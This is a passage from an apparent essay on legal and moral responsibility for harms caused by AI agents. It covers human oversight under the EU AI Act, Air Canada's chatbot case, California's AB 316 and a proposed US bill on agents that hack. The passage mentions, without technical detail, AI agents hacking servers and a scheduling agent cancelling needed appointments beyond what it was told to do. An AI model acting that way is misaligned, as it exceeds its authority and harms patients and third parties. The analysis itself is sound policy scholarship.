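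Courts can also look beyond the person who signed. Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. In *Ayinde* (2025), which also concerned false citations, the High Court in London told the profession's leaders to take practical measures against the problem and warned that it would ask in future cases whether they had. In the clinic, the equivalent would be to ask the director how much time she gave the clerk.

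Scientific journals have a similar rule about authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to agree to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure someone investigates any doubts about it. It bars chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The accountability it requires of authors is close to answerability in Kiener's sense. A statistician may be unable to check a colleague's laboratory work, but she can make sure someone looks into a complaint.

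In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a paper with AI-generated pictures, including one of a rat with impossible anatomy and meaningless labels. The authors had disclosed which tool they used. The journal retracted the paper within days. Its publisher said that one peer reviewer had objected to the figures, that the authors had not responded, and that the journal had failed to act. The authors and editors are to blame, because they could have stopped publication and the reviewer could not.

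Programmers who contribute to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to their code to certify, among other things, that they have the right to submit it. The project's rules forbid AI agents from adding this line. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and an "Assisted-by" line should name the tool. Maintainers can enforce these rules by refusing code that breaks them.

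A competent programmer can test whether the model's code works, but she may have no way to find out whether the model copied part of it from someone else's program, which bears directly on what she certifies. She can decline to submit the code, but if that were the only way to avoid blame, she could never use such a tool. The model's developer, who chose the training data, is better placed to prevent copying.

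The clerk's approval resembles a lawyer's signature but lacks most of the conditions that make it fair to hold a lawyer responsible for what he signs. LoDuca could decide how long to spend on the filing and could check it against public records. The clerk did not choose the agent or her deadline, and the log may not have shown what the appointments were for.

### What the EU AI Act requires of the overseer

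The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14, the provider, roughly the developer, must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. For some systems that identify people from a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

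The clinic's agent would probably fall outside these rules, because the Act's list includes emergency triage but not ordinary appointment booking. An amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, authority and an understanding of the system, so a criticism in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, that such laws require an overseer to be present without ensuring that she can oversee anything, only partly applies to it. These requirements resemble the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues think an effective reviewer needs. The Act has much less on self-control, apart from a vague duty to support overseers. A deployer might train its reviewer well, authorise her to stop the system, and then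 give her 600 cases an hour. The Act also sets no general test of whether reviewers catch errors, so a company could document everyone's training without finding out whether they do.

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, examine this requirement in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). They doubt that the law should regulate awareness of the bias rather than the bias itself, and they expect the requirement to be hard to enforce. They also object that it falls mainly on providers, although the bias depends partly on the working conditions that deployers set. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people use AI, and they want both providers and deployers to be accountable for the result.

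Their doubts about awareness fit the finding by Wu and colleagues that programmers who knew of security incidents were no more careful than others. Telling the clerk that she may trust the agent too much takes the developer almost no effort. Redesigning the log so that she can check each booking would probably help more, though it would take more work.

Still, the Act rightly penalises the provider or deployer rather than the employee at the screen. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. But fines don't compensate victims, and AIhub points out that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault.

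### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them significantly. To prevent the rubber-stamping that Green warned about, European data protection authorities adopted guidance in 2018 under which the employee who reviews a decision must have "the authority and competence to change the decision".

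Drivers tested the point in a case against Uber, which had cut off their accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the appeal court found that human involvement in several of the decisions had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that its employees were qualified to judge the cases or had actually judged them.

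In the *SCHUFA* case, also from 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a German agency that calculates credit scores. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, rejecting the agency's argument that only the banks made decisions. The agency therefore keeps its duties even when a bank employee makes the final lending decision. This seems right, because the agency knows how it calculates the score and can correct it, while the bank employee may see only a number.

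How strongly people rely on a score is an imperfect test because, like Douer and Meyer's measure, it cannot distinguish blind agreement from careful agreement. In the Uber case, the appeal court looked at what the reviewers were able to judge, which is closer to what matters morally. If a court treated the clinic's cancellations the same way, the clinic would have to show what its clerk knew and what happened when she refused a batch.

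### Companies that answer without a reviewer

Nobody reviewed the chatbot answer that led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduction after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, recounts how the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, responsible for its own bad answer. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

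In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal based the airline's liability on fault, finding that it had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own policy, but Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the airline's website was less reliable than another.

California has since rejected this defence by statute, in AB 316. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, describes it as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

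The guardrail is weaker than it sounds because defendants may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A developer who shares Matthias's view could drop his conclusion that the machine acted by itself and still argue his premise that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The developer could also use the clerk's approval as evidence that the clinic was at fault. That is fair if the developer gave her a usable log. If the log was missing or unusable, the court should hear about that too.

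When a task passes through agents from several companies, AB 316 seems to bar every company from blaming the AI, because it covers every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly did the harm. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, argues instead that the statute doesn't specify which company this applies to. Her worry about proof is more serious. If one company's agent picks another's while the task is running, the clinic may not know which agents worked for it, and the patient cannot show who contributed what. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records that make this traceable.

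### What approval authorises

Traditional agency law, which covers people who act for others, might also make a company responsible. Dickinson Wright notes that a leading American summary of that law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't claim that its software acted independently. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that courts may still apply some of the same ideas to AI agents. Repeatedly letting an agent do a kind of task without intervening might count as giving it implied authority to do it. Knowingly accepting the benefits of an agent's unauthorised act may count as authorising it afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

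A history of approvals could then become legally important. Salerno and colleagues warned that repeated approval may show only that people are tired. Treating repeated approval as a grant of authority makes sense when an outsider is involved, because the outsider can't see how tired the clerk was and needs to know whether the clinic accepts responsibility for its agent. But the approvals would be a poor guide to whether the clerk is to blame.

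Ratification requires knowledge, so reading the log can create responsibility that the clinic did not have before. If an audit finds that the agent has been cancelling follow-ups, and the director keeps the freed slots because they shorten the waiting list, she has accepted the cancellations. But a director should not escape responsibility by deliberately leaving the log unread, and under negligence law she can be judged by what she ought to have known.

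### Hacking and the missing intention

Laws against hacking are harder to apply to agents, because they mostly require a person to have broken in intentionally or knowingly. A company whose agent breaks into a server may have known nothing about it. According to Dickinson Wright, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law, arguing that a company can't escape the consequences by claiming "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the case.

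Daniel Gervais and John Nay think courts can find the missing intention without looking for a mind. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises their argument. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, so they could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and assign it to a person or company. Gervais and Nay suggest weighing five things:

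- how far the agent departed from what a person had told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles
- whether its designers meant people to trust it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting was

This could help a victim get compensation, but it is less convincing as a ground for blame or prison. When a court attributes knowledge to a corporation, usually some employee had that knowledge, but nobody knew that Alice's booking agent was breaking into a server. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that experts at a panel for congressional staff in October 2026 likewise warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

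### The AI Agent Accountability Act

To close this gap, the American senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either the developer or the operator.

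The developer's standard is close to the two conditions for moral responsibility. It covers what the developer knew or should have known, and it demands only reasonable safeguards, which a developer has the power to build. The operator's standard is less clear in this summary. Recklessness normally means disregarding a risk one is aware of. If it is enough that the agent was "reckless", a business could face prosecution for running software it had good reason to trust. Hawley's own description, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is fairer because he would make users liable for their own recklessness in deploying agents.

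Neither standard depends on anyone having approved the agent's actions. That is sensible if agents act so fast and so often that detailed human supervision is often impossible, as METR president Chris Painter said at a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Companies then use other AI systems to monitor the agents. Requiring a person to sign off on each action would give prosecutors someone to charge without giving that person enough time to review the actions.

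Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill. It had not become law by early December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it among the proposals that the next Congress may consider. If the bill hasn't passed by the time that Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

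The bill's chances of passing are hard to judge. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hold the industry back. Even if the bill passes, it would do nothing for the clinic's patient, because it concerns hacking.

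### Terms that make the customer "solely responsible"

While lawmakers try to make developers responsible, at least one large developer is reportedly moving responsibility to its customers. According to Dickinson Wright, which does not name the company, the developer's updated commercial terms make a business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. That phrase is not enough to tell whether the clause covers only a customer's use of a wrong answer or also an agent that breaks into someone's server. Contracts like this often contain exceptions too.

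The clause does not stop the patient from suing the developer, because she did not agree to the contract. It may, however, prevent the clinic from recovering its losses from the developer, and a small clinic can seldom negotiate the clause.

"Solely" is hardly ever true as a claim about moral responsibility. The clinic decides what the agent may delete and who checks it, and should answer for those decisions. But it can't retrain the model and doesn't know how often the agent has made the same mistake for other customers. The developer can retrain the model and find out how often the mistake happens, and a clause that frees it from paying gives it less reason to do either. The terms would be easier to defend if the developer published the agent's error rates and supplied a log good enough to catch the errors, because the customer would then have some of the knowledge it needs to be responsible.

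### Hilbert's layers

In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (*PNAS*, 2026), Hilbert proposes a way to trace responsibility through all these parties. He argues that people make deliberate choices at every stage of building and using a machine-learning system, starting with the objective that training will optimise. He distinguishes five layers of these choices, which the table applies to the clinic.

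| Layer | Who chooses | Choices in the clinic case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Developer and investors | What training rewards the model for |
| 1. Training | Developer | Which data to use and which behaviour to correct |
| 2. Deployment | Provider and deployer | Whether the agent may cancel follow-ups, and what its log shows |
| 3. Use | User | How to word the standing task |
| 4. Duty of care | User and operator | How to check the agent's work and respond to early mistakes |

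For each layer, a court would ask whether the choice belonged to the party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the liability the party should bear. The more specifically someone intended the harmful output, the more culpable they are, with purpose the most culpable, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Review belongs to layer 4, so a clerk's approval is one of many choices the court would consider.

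Hilbert thinks courts are already moving this way, but he misdescribes one of his examples, *Mobley v. Workday*. He says the court held a company liable as the principal because it had used AI to screen job applicants. Dickinson Wright and Mondaq report that the court only let the claims proceed, on the theory that Workday, which supplied the software, could be liable as the employers' agent. That partly eases Hilbert's worry that agency law may not reach beyond the deployer, since here it may reach the vendor.

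His central idea, the appeal to intention, is weaker. The developer intended to build a useful scheduler, and nobody there intended to cancel needed appointments. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it nonsense to deny that we intend the means we choose. But the agent selected these cancellations, and the developer didn't choose them as a means to anything. If the developer is responsible, it is because it could have foreseen this kind of harm and reduced the risk. Hilbert accepts foreseeability as the test for harms that nobody intended, so the appeal to intention adds little in disputed cases.

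He also thinks a good warning can shift responsibility to the user. He imagines a die that does damage if the same number comes up five times in a row, and puts the chance at 0.01%, which is roughly right for one particular number. For any number, the chance is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%, in five rolls, and about 47% in 1,000 rolls. A warning should therefore state the risk over the whole period of use. The die warning works because a user who has rolled four sixes in a row can see the danger and stop. The clinic gets no such sign before a bad batch, so a warning that the agent "may make mistakes" shifts much less responsibility to the clinic.

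Another popular model compares AI systems to dogs. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. A city's advice chatbot is like a Pomeranian, whose owner must correct its mistakes and compensate anyone harmed. Software that ranks emergency patients is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. The comparison makes it easy to find someone to pay compensation. But a dog's owner didn't breed it or design its brain, so the comparison fits the developer of an AI system less well than a clinic that uses it.

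Hilbert's most useful suggestion for the patient is that courts should presume a defect whenever a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Normally, someone who sues for negligence has to prove what the company should have done differently, which is very hard for an outsider when the system is a large model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, contains a more limited presumption for technically complex cases. Under Hilbert's rule, the developer would have to produce its test results and explain why the log did not show which bookings were follow-ups, neither of which the clerk could have done.
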